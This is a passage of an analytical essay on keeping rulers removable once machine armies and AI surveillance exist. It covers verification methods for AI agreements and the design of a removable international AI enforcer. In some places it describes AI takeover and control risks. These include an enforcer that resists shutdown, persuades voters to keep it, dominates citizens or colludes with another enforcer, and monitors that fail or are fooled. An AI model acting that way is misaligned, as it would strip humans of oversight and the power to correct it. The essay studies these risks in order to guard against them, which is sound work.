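Some governments claim a right to rule that no failure could end. Iran's constitution, as revised in 1989, let an assembly of clerics dismiss the supreme leader but declared that the state's Islamic character could not be changed. In 2018 China's legislature wrote into the first article of the constitution that Communist Party leadership is the defining feature of Chinese socialism. Marxist-Leninist parties have traditionally justified their rule by claiming to understand the direction of history.

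A claim to rule by divine or historical right doesn't always imply permanence. Chinese emperors claimed the Mandate of Heaven, but people believed that Heaven could withdraw it from a bad dynasty and that a successful rebellion was evidence it had. Anyone who believed this would have a reason to keep rebellion possible, since an emperor with a machine army could stay in power after losing the Mandate.

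People who believe in a permanent mandate to rule may still want to remove a particular ruler. In October 1976, less than a month after Mao Zedong's death, his successor Hua Guofeng and other leaders used the unit that guarded the party's leaders to arrest the Gang of Four, a radical faction that included Mao's widow. If that unit had consisted of machines loyal to the faction, people who thought the faction was ruining the party might have had no way to stop it. A sincere communist could therefore support the rule's protection against an irremovable leader.

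The same communist would have no such reason to keep the party itself removable. The wording proposed earlier covers closed ruling groups as well as rulers, and this is where it conflicts most directly with permanent mandates. Under it, a party could keep teaching that history had chosen it, ban its rivals and govern for a century, but it couldn't use machines to make sure its rule never ended. Party leaders might reasonably say that this denies the most important part of their doctrine.

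The rule's defenders would answer that every ruling group can make terrible mistakes, and Communist parties have admitted some of theirs. In 1981 the Chinese party condemned the Cultural Revolution as a grave error for which Mao was chiefly responsible. But it added that it had corrected the error itself, and a believer can accept that individual leaders are fallible while holding that the party as a whole always recovers. Twelver Shiites go further and regard their twelve Imams as infallible, though they don't extend this to the clerics who have ruled Iran.

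Fallibility is therefore a contested premise, and a rule based on it isn't neutral towards people who sincerely believe in an infallible ruler or party. But accepting the premise requires less than accepting any case for democracy. It requires only some doubt that a ruling group and all its successors will govern well forever. People who disagree about almost everything else can share that doubt, perhaps most readily about one another's governments.

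### A people that wants to bind itself

Suppose a country has suffered several civil wars, and in an honest referendum 90 percent of its voters choose to hand power permanently to an AI guardian and its robot police. An outside power that forbade this would be overriding a popular choice. Popper held that no majority may give up the power to dismiss its government. But he started from the aim of preventing tyranny, and these voters think civil war is worse.

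Walzer's view of political communities gives a different answer. He describes the contract underlying a community, in Edmund Burke's words, as one that includes the dead and the unborn, and adds that a community's political forms "are never entirely worked out in a single generation". If the voting age is 18, then 60 years after the referendum only people aged 78 or over could have voted in it. Everyone younger would live under a guardian they hadn't chosen and couldn't dismiss. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the country still approved, because nobody who had changed their mind could act on it.

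The rule allows strong commitments. A people may require large majorities to amend its constitution, give its judges lifetime posts or keep a hereditary monarch. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would abolish human dignity or democracy as principles of the state. That clause protects principles without keeping any particular group in office, and judges, officials and citizens must uphold it for it to work. Ulysses, the usual example of self-binding, had his crew tie him to the mast only until the ship passed the Sirens.

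This won't satisfy everyone in the imagined country. Its voters might correctly judge that the guardian would govern better than any of their politicians, and the rule would still stop them from giving it permanent power. Some of them might die in the next civil war as a result. A defender of the rule has to accept that harm for the sake of later generations, and because outsiders can't tell the rare guardian that deserves permanent power from the others.

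### What the rule tolerates

In 1994 Rwanda's government organised a genocide that killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. Rebels overthrew it that July. The government complied with the removability rule throughout, because it relied on soldiers, militias and ordinary people with machetes, and its rapid fall proved that it was removable. The rule concerns only whether rulers can fall, so a government can comply with it and still kill a great many people before it is overthrown.

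The contrast with Rawls shows how unusual this is. Mueller explains that in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asked liberal peoples to tolerate "decent" non-liberal ones, which respect human rights and give at least some of their members a say in politics. Rawls also described "benevolent absolutisms", which respect human rights but give people no meaningful role in political decisions. In his view, respecting human rights was enough to protect a state from forceful intervention. He would have allowed sanctions against governments that oppress their people, and military force in grave cases.

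| Regime | Rawls | Removability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent absolutism with human guards | No forceful intervention | Permitted |
| Benevolent absolutism with an unstoppable machine army | No forceful intervention | Army forbidden |
| Murderous dictatorship with human guards | Sanctions, then possibly force | Permitted |
| Murderous dictatorship with an unstoppable machine army | Sanctions, then possibly force | Army forbidden |

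Most people would find the murderous dictatorship with human guards much worse than the benevolent ruler with machines. The rule treats the benevolent ruler as worse because it is based on what can still be corrected. That is a poor justification to offer the dictatorship's victims, since nobody can undo their deaths.

A separate ban on atrocities would cover the worst cases. It could use the wording of Walzer's exceptions for massacre, enslavement and mass expulsion, and the night-watchman proposal already lists genocide among the things its system would prevent. The justification for such a ban would be about as neutral as that for the removability rule. Walzer noted that foreigners can safely assume that the victims, at least, condemn these acts, whatever their political traditions. The ban would still not cover Luban's medium-sized dictatorship, with its few score executions and few hundred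 tortures a year. A threshold low enough to cover that regime would also cover most of the governments whose agreement the treaty needs.

The rule also treats a bloody revolution as a sufficient way to remove rulers, even if it kills as many people as past civil wars did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about whether revolutionary war is justified against "lesser tyrannies", which violate civil and political rights but don't kill, maim or enslave people. If it isn't, citizens of a mild dictatorship may have a way to remove their rulers that they could never rightly use. They would have to hope for a peaceful coup or for a government that gave way to demonstrations.

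### Adding "without bloodshed"

The obvious remedy is to require that people be able to remove their rulers without bloodshed. Popper defined democracy in almost the same words, so adding this requirement could turn the rule into a demand for democratic government, depending on who must be removable and how reliably.

Closed groups have often removed a ruler peacefully. Saudi princes and clerics, for example, deposed King Saud a few weeks after Khrushchev's fall. Even whole autocratic regimes often end without deaths, as 125 of the 223 in the Geddes data did. Elections ended 59 of the 223, and even if all 59 of those endings were bloodless, at least 66 of the other 164, or 40 percent, were too.

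The extra words would therefore change little at the rule's existing threshold. If a determined attempt at removal has a 10 percent chance of success, and 40 percent of successes are bloodless, the chance of a bloodless success is 4 percent, well above the required 1 percent. With that share of bloodless successes, a regime would fail the stricter test only if the overall chance of success were below 2.5 percent. The share would be lower under a dictator who expected to be killed after losing power, but many autocracies that rely on human soldiers would still pass.

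By contrast, a treaty that required ruling groups to be *reliably* removable without bloodshed would in effect require democracy. East Germany's communists gave way peacefully in 1989, but they could have chosen to shoot. People outside a closed ruling group can count on removing it without bloodshed only if the group will obey a procedure that lets them replace it, and the only well-tested procedure of that kind is a competitive election. China's leaders and the Gulf monarchies would have good reason to reject such a treaty.

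## Enforcing the rule, and whether the enforcer must be removable

An enforcer of the removability rule has to judge whether people could remove a ruler who is still in power. Only a serious attempt to remove the ruler would settle this, and in most countries years pass without one. The enforcer also needs the power to inspect governments and stop them from breaking the rule, so it could become a tyrant itself.

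### The Botswana problem

Political scientists faced the same difficulty when they sorted countries into democracies and dictatorships. In *Classifying Political Regimes*, Alvarez, Cheibub, Przeworski and colleagues (1996) called a country a democracy only if the governing party could lose an election and would leave office if it did. They could not tell whether Botswana qualified. It had held multiparty elections since independence in 1966, with little repression and no apparent fraud, and the Botswana Democratic Party had won every one by a wide margin. The party might have been popular and willing to leave if it lost, or it might have held elections only because it was sure to win.

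In other countries, events had shown whether the ruling party would leave office if it lost. Japan's Liberal Democrats governed from 1955 until they lost an election in 1993 and handed over power. Malaysia's governing coalition failed to win a majority of votes in 1969, declared an emergency, closed parliament and rewrote the rules so that it would not lose again. Alvarez and his co-authors therefore counted Japan as a democracy for the whole period and Malaysia as a dictatorship from the start. They admitted that this inference was a leap, because a party's willingness to leave may change. It did change in Malaysia, where the coalition left office after losing in 2018.

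They had no such evidence for Botswana. "Err we must," they wrote, and they chose to count all such countries as dictatorships, knowing that some were probably democracies. That choice determined the classification of 389 of their 4,730 country-years. When Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010) extended the data to 2008 in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, the share of doubtful cases rose to 11.9 percent, mostly because incumbents in several former Soviet republics always won. They described a party that kept winning because it was popular and one that could not be removed as "observationally equivalent".

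Botswana's voters showed in 2024 that they could remove their ruling party. *Seismic change in Botswana* (Motseta, 2024) reports that President Mokgweetsi Masisi conceded defeat with his party running fourth in the parliamentary count, ending its 58 years in power. The cautious choice had therefore probably misclassified a democracy as a dictatorship for decades. A scholar can correct that mistake, but an enforcer that made it might have imposed sanctions on a government that voters could dismiss at any election.

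### Why waiting for outcomes fails

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a regime has an ordinary annual removal rate of 5 percent or an entrenched one of 0.1 percent. Each year without a removal slightly favours entrenchment. After *t* such years, the evidence favours it by a ratio of

(0.999 / 0.95)^*t*.

The ratio in favour of entrenchment reaches 20 to 1 after about 60 years, or after about 156 years if the alternative is the 2 percent rate typical of monarchies. Even then the observer may be wrong, because they can't tell from a quiet record whether nobody could remove the government or few people wanted to. Botswana's 58 years, for example, would have favoured entrenchment by about 18 to 1.

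Evidence of 20 to 1 also leaves more doubt when entrenchment is rare. If one regime in ten is entrenched, 60 quiet years raise the probability that a particular regime is entrenched to only about 69 percent. Reaching 95 percent takes about 102 quiet years.

Failed attempts to remove a ruler provide faster evidence of entrenchment. If half of all serious attempts succeed against an ordinary regime and one in a hundred against an entrenched one, five failures in a row favour entrenchment by about 30 to 1. But at one attempt every ten years, five failures take half a century, and many of the people who make them will die or go to prison. If only one attempt in ten succeeds against an ordinary regime, it takes 32 failures in a row to favour entrenchment by 20 to 1.

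A long record of outcomes also loses most of its value when the ruler's forces change. North Korea's history with human guards is little help in predicting how an uprising would go a year after machines had replaced them. An enforcer that relied on outcomes would have to start a new record after the replacement, when waiting would be most dangerous. It must therefore inspect what a ruler is able to do.

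### What inspectors could check

The bans proposed earlier turn removability into narrower questions, such as who can refuse an order, who can change the machines' instructions and which records an agency can search together.

Inspectors should run drills to test whether operators can refuse, because a person's presence in the control room is not enough to show it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes officers in recent conflicts who approved the output of AI targeting systems after as little as twenty seconds, spent mainly on confirming a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified anyone. In a drill, inspectors could pick operators at random, tell them to withhold consent, and see whether the machines stop. The choice has to be random because a ruler could otherwise learn which operators were inclined to refuse, and dismiss them. If 1 percent of the machines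 kept running after consent lapsed, testing 300 machines at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did.

A drill can't reveal a hidden loyalty, and it tests only whether people can refuse particular orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that human security forces also restrain a government because they could overthrow it or let others do so. To assess that restraint, inspectors would have to estimate how human troops would fare against the machines, and they couldn't test this realistically without a civil war.

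Some of the control over the machines' instructions is easier to examine. A weapon can be designed to accept a change only if several institutions sign it with cryptographic keys, which are long secret numbers. Inspectors could count the people who hold keys, watch them approve an update and confirm that the weapons reject an update with a signature missing. But the weapons would also pass this test if a ruler had secretly copied everyone's keys. Inspectors could reduce this risk by having the institutions create new keys in front of them, on devices that never release the keys.

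Surveillance records are the hardest to check, because a merged copy of the country's phone and camera data could sit on ordinary servers in any office building. Inspectors could compare search logs with the annual limit, but the ruler might keep illegal searches out of the logs, so inspectors would probably depend on reports from people who knew about the system. If 200 engineers and analysts know, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, inspectors have about an 87 percent chance of receiving at least one report. If automation has cut the number to 20, the chance is 18 percent. Automation therefore makes violations harder to discover because fewer people know about them, and the smaller number of people involved is also much of the reason it makes orders harder to refuse.

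### How far verification research reaches

Nuclear inspectors can tell power-station fuel from bomb material by measuring how far the uranium has been enriched. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no such physical difference between permitted and prohibited computations. Most research on verifying AI agreements tries to supply a substitute for that physical evidence.

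*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the broadest plan, with six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, although many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, but they work less well when the violator has few accomplices or loyal ones.

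Their plan covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so it could help an enforcer find a secret effort to train a powerful model. But it doesn't cover most of what the removability rule forbids. A police drone carries only a small computer, and merging phone records may need no AI chips at all.

Even within large data centres, the tools are immature. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for treaties were the furthest from working. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record a data centre's network traffic for later checking.

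In April, Ansari also noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported one in November for a single chip. The method used readings from a sensor on the chip's power supply to model permitted work, then flagged anything that didn't fit. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so the method needs a much lower rate or an easy second check. Kimpson also found that a monitor built from corrupted recordings could miss training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would run a similar risk if they learned what a normal police force looks like from the government's own demonstrations.

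*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) is the research closest to the rule. It examines a tamper-resistant processor that would accompany an AI chip and either prove how the chip's owner had used it or block certain uses. States might use such processors to prove to one another that their drones require a human decision. Aarne and Petrie add that whoever controls the AI systems in a largely AI-based military in effect controls the country, so the same processors could protect civilian control at home.

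They call the military application quite speculative. An army might swap the restricted chip for an unrestricted one when war began, and foreign inspectors would need to check the installation without learning the drone's other secrets. The chip itself can't solve the problem, because it could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

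Physical access may matter more than clever hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that on-site inspections can often stand in for technical methods that don't exist yet. This should hold for robot forces, which need factories, depots and maintenance crews. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that some autonomous weapons would be inherently hard to verify, and recommends that governments discourage their development now. An enforcer starting today could probably verify a limit on the number of armed machines a government owns. Conditions on their software would be much harder to verify, and a ban on merging records would be the hardest.

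### False alarms and late alarms

Suppose an enforcer inspects 190 countries a year and wrongly accuses 1 percent of those that comply. Suppose also that one government violates the rule every five years and that inspectors catch it 90 percent of the time. The enforcer would make about ten false accusations for every true one. If a second team, with the same error rates but independent errors, then re-inspected each accused country, the true accusations it confirmed would outnumber the false ones by more than eight to one.

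The first response to an alarm should therefore be another inspection. A more forceful response requires stronger evidence. Let *F* be the harm done by acting against an innocent government and *M* the harm done by failing to act against a guilty one. The enforcer should act when the probability of guilt exceeds

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If permanent tyranny would be 20 times as bad as a mistaken intervention, intervention is justified once the probability of tyranny exceeds about 5 percent. A mistaken demand to see a drone depot does very little harm, so mere suspicion is enough to justify one. A mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state may do so much harm that no realistic evidence would justify attacking.

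Delay also makes cheating more attractive. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that have agreed to limit their AI development. A bloc that cheats may win the resulting race, but the race may also end in a catastrophe for both. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation, and the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a bloc does better to comply as long as cheating first gives it less than about a 74 percent chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance close to even, because the other bloc can respond before the cheater has built a lead.

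A similar calculation applies to a ruler who is thinking of building a machine army. Let his present, removable position be worth 1 to him and an irremovable one be worth *V*. If he has a chance *q* of finishing before anyone stops him, and loses everything if he fails, he will gain by trying when

*V* × *q* > 1.

If permanent power is worth three times as much to a ruler as remaining removable, inspectors must keep his chance of gaining it below a third. A dictator who expects prison or execution after losing power may value permanence far more highly. If he values it 20 times as much, even a 5 percent chance of success would tempt him.

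Faster detection also reduces the force an enforcer needs. If inspectors find the violation while the ruler is still ordering parts, his suppliers can stop selling to him, foreign governments can freeze his assets, and his own officers, who have the most to lose, can still act on the news. If inspectors find it a year after the robots arrive, the enforcer must be able to defeat the robots. Good inspection could therefore make an all-powerful enforcer unnecessary in most countries.

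The United States and China are harder cases because nobody could safely use force against either, even at an early stage. Each might comply only because the other did. Such reciprocity could work for machine armies, because they also threaten foreigners. It would work less well for domestic surveillance, which mainly harms the country's own citizens and so gives a rival government little reason to retaliate.

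### The enforcer's dilemma

An enforcer strong enough to stop any late violation could inspect anywhere in the world and use irresistible force, which are close to the powers the rule denies to governments. If nobody can remove it, it is an entrenched ruler by the rule's standard. But if the governments it restrains can remove it, a dictator who wants a machine army can begin by disabling the enforcer.

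The conflict is hard to avoid because an enforcer that would probably last a century needs an annual removal rate of about 0.1 percent, the same as that of an entrenched ruling group.

The enforcer avoids ruling only as long as it upholds a short list of bans and leaves everything else to governments. A system that can defeat every army could also set taxes or choose presidents. One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* thought that a global monopoly on violence came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, whatever its founders intended.

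The reply is weaker still if the enforcer is far more capable than people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests a hypothetical superintelligent authority with limited duties against six requirements for legitimate government and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures by limiting the authority's scope and helping it withstand stress. Rost sees no institutional remedy for the other two, which are that citizens couldn't follow its reasons and that it would always have the capacity to dominate them. It would also face constant pressure to take on more duties, since by assumption it could do any task better than a human institution.

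A partial solution to the dilemma is an enforcer that a broad group could end easily but no single government could. Like a popular elected government, it could last a long time and remain removable. The proposals differ mainly in how they would create the broad group.

### Amendment by the major powers

The night-watchman proposal contains both sides of the dilemma. The system would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders had agreed on. Those procedures would be deliberately difficult, requiring a consensus of the world's major powers to change the system's duties or retire it.

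Requiring consensus to retire the enforcing system protects it from any one government it restrains, but also lets one satisfied government keep it running against the wishes of all the others. Suppose a determined campaign gives each power a 50 percent chance of agreeing to retire the system, and the powers decide independently. Five powers would reach consensus about 3 percent of the time, which is above the rule's 1 percent threshold for removability. With eight powers, the chance falls to 0.4 percent, and the system counts as irremovable.

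The proposal avoids naming the United States and China in the procedure, because neither may matter much in a hundred years. Someone must therefore decide which countries count as major powers. If the night watchman decides, it chooses the only people who can dismiss it. The proposal suggests that a panel of humans or AI systems could settle ambiguities in the night watchman's duties, or that the night watchman could simulate what such a panel would agree to. But if the night watchman's judgement had gone wrong, a panel it simulated would be no check on it.

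Bargaining could also block an exit that nearly everyone wanted. Another reader pointed out that negotiations depend on what happens if they fail, and today the last resort is war. If a night watchman had banned war, failed negotiations would leave the night watchman in charge, so any power that benefited from the arrangement could refuse every offer.

The consensus would also be among governments, without their citizens' involvement. Rulers might jointly remove the night watchman so that each could rule their own country permanently.

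### An expiry date

The enforcer's founders could require a vote to continue it, rather than a vote to end it. Aarne and Petrie work out such a scheme for rules built into AI chips. A group of major states would have to approve every new set of rules unanimously, and each set would expire after perhaps three months. If the states disagreed about new rules, a majority could extend the old ones. Without that provision, a single state could threaten to let everyone's chips lock down unless it got what it wanted.

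To compare voting rules for ending an enforcer, suppose that five powers decide independently. Each has a 20 percent chance of wanting to end a good enforcer and a 60 percent chance of wanting to end a bad one.

| Procedure | Chance that a good enforcer ends | Chance that a bad enforcer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ends only if all five agree | 0.03% | 8% |
| Ends unless all five renew it | 67% | 99% |
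| Ends unless a majority renews it | 6% | 68% |

Majority renewal is the best compromise of the three. Requiring consensus to remove the enforcer would almost always keep a good one but would usually keep a bad one too, while unanimous renewal would let any dictator among the five veto enforcement. Real governments influence one another, so the figures would differ, but the ranking would probably stay the same.

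Rost raises the problem that identifiable human institutions must hold the power to override a superintelligent authority, and must be able to use it without abilities beyond their own. An expiry date also helps here, because a committee could decline to sign a renewal even though no committee could outwit such a system.

The enforcer would still have to obey the expiry date. Its founders could make this more likely by holding it to the proposed ban on automated forces, so that its machines stopped unless human operators kept renewing their consent. If no country supplied more than one in twenty operators, at least ten governments would have to act together to withdraw half of them. The enforcer would respond more slowly than a fully automated one, and rulers might bribe or threaten operators from their own countries. But it wouldn't have the irresistible force that creates the dilemma, because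 it would depend on thousands of people who could refuse.

It could also comply with much of the surveillance ban, because it mainly needs to inspect governments' equipment and has little reason to record whom citizens meet. Looking for hidden bioweapons would require wider searches. One reader of the night-watchman proposal suggested using AI inspectors and erasing everything they saw except the official report. Another replied that once there was a precedent for such searches, governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

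If the enforcer's mandate ends on a fixed date, rulers who expect it to lapse can prepare by building factories that could quickly switch to making armed robots. Holding the renewal vote a year or two before the mandate expires would give other countries time to respond if the vote failed.

### Several enforcers

The night-watchman proposal also considers having a Chinese system oversee the United States and its allies while an American system oversees everybody else. Neither side would have to trust a machine the other had built. But the proposal leaves open what would happen if the American system tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese system tried to stop the American one.

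The effect of adding enforcers depends on how many must agree. Suppose each misses 10 percent of violations and wrongly condemns 5 percent of innocent governments, with independent errors. If either of two enforcers can act alone, they miss 1 percent of violations but condemn nearly 10 percent of innocent governments. If both must agree, they condemn only 0.25 percent of innocent governments but miss 19 percent of violations. If two of three must agree, they miss about 3 percent of violations and condemn less than 1 percent of innocent governments, both better than a single enforcer.

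These gains disappear if the enforcers make the same mistakes, as they might if their builders used similar models or training data. Rost expects checks that are independent among human institutions to fail together against a superintelligent institution, because they all rely on the same human ability to oversee it. The enforcers might also cooperate against everyone else. Two systems' ability to restrain each other doesn't make them easier for the rest of the world to remove, and nobody could stop them if they agreed to divide the world between them.

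Aarne and Petrie describe a version that needs no second army. Rival blocs would each supply security components for the same chips, so that neither could exploit a weakness without getting past the other's component. Other countries could then trust the chips unless the blocs colluded. But a government that found a way around all the components could become the only one free of the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states.

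### Clauses that nobody may change

Popper held that a democratic constitution should exclude only changes that endanger democracy. This suggests separating the bans on irremovable rule from the body that enforces them. A treaty could make the bans permanent while leaving the enforcer, its methods and its staff open to change. The permanent part would be very small, and its purpose would be to keep other things changeable.

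In a passage that Club Troppo reprints, Popper added that anyone designing institutions to protect democracy must allow for anti-democratic tendencies among the ruled as well as the rulers. The people who can dismiss an enforcer may also do so for bad reasons, which makes a permanent ban attractive.

Countries have tried to make parts of their constitutions permanent, with mixed results. From 1884, French law forbade any proposal to abolish the republican form of government. In July 1940, after defeat by Germany, parliament voted by a large majority to let Philippe Pétain draw up a new constitution, and the republic ended. Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to a single term and barred amendments to that limit. The supreme court set the limit aside in 2015, and Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. In both countries, the people responsible for applying the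 provision stopped doing so even though its text had not changed.

An AI enforcer might actually apply an unamendable clause forever. That would have protected the Honduran term limit, but it would also make a drafting mistake permanent. Future generations may find that the figures in the ban on automated forces are wrong or that the ban blocks something they badly need. Only the general principle is worth making permanent, but it needs an interpreter, and the interpreter could gradually change its meaning.

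Aarne and Petrie consider chips whose rules could only become more permissive over time. An enforcer with the same restriction could never extend its own powers, which would address the worry that its duties will expand. But it also could not ban a new mechanism of entrenchment, and any fixed list of banned mechanisms will eventually be out of date.

Like the institutions that *AGI and Lock-in* considers, the enforcer could instead resist all change except from endorsed sources. It would have to withstand sabotage, bribery and attack but obey a proper vote to dismiss it. Building it might take some of the same techniques as locking in a particular set of values, and its designers would have to avoid including anything that blocked progress. The removability rule permits such an enforcer if the vote could really happen.

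The weak point is the endorsed source, here the vote on whether to keep the enforcer. A superhumanly persuasive enforcer might talk voters into keeping it, and governments that control their elections could produce any result they wanted. An enforcer allowed to disregard votes it considers unfree could also disregard a vote to dismiss it. A separate body that has no power over weapons and doesn't rely on the enforcer's systems would have to certify the result.

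Several of these safeguards fit together. A treaty might provide:

The enforcer may enforce only the listed bans, and three quarters of the member states must approve any addition to the list. Its authority ends every five years unless a majority of the states renew it. Its machines must stop unless operators from many countries regularly renew their consent, and no country may supply more than 5% of the operators. When the enforcer's authority ends, the member states must disable its weapons, and nobody may inherit them.

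The last sentence matters because removing an ordinary ruler usually hands his powers to somebody else. If the enforcer's weapons passed to whoever dismissed it, every ambitious government would have a reason to get the enforcer dismissed. Five years is another judgement call. It is long enough for the enforcer to complete an investigation and short enough for most adults to see several renewals.

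The greatest weakness of this arrangement is that governments would cast the votes. If most of them wanted to entrench themselves, they could let the enforcer lapse and then do so. A public vote would help only in countries that count votes honestly. Raising the number of votes needed to end the enforcer would protect it from such governments but also make a bad enforcer harder to remove.
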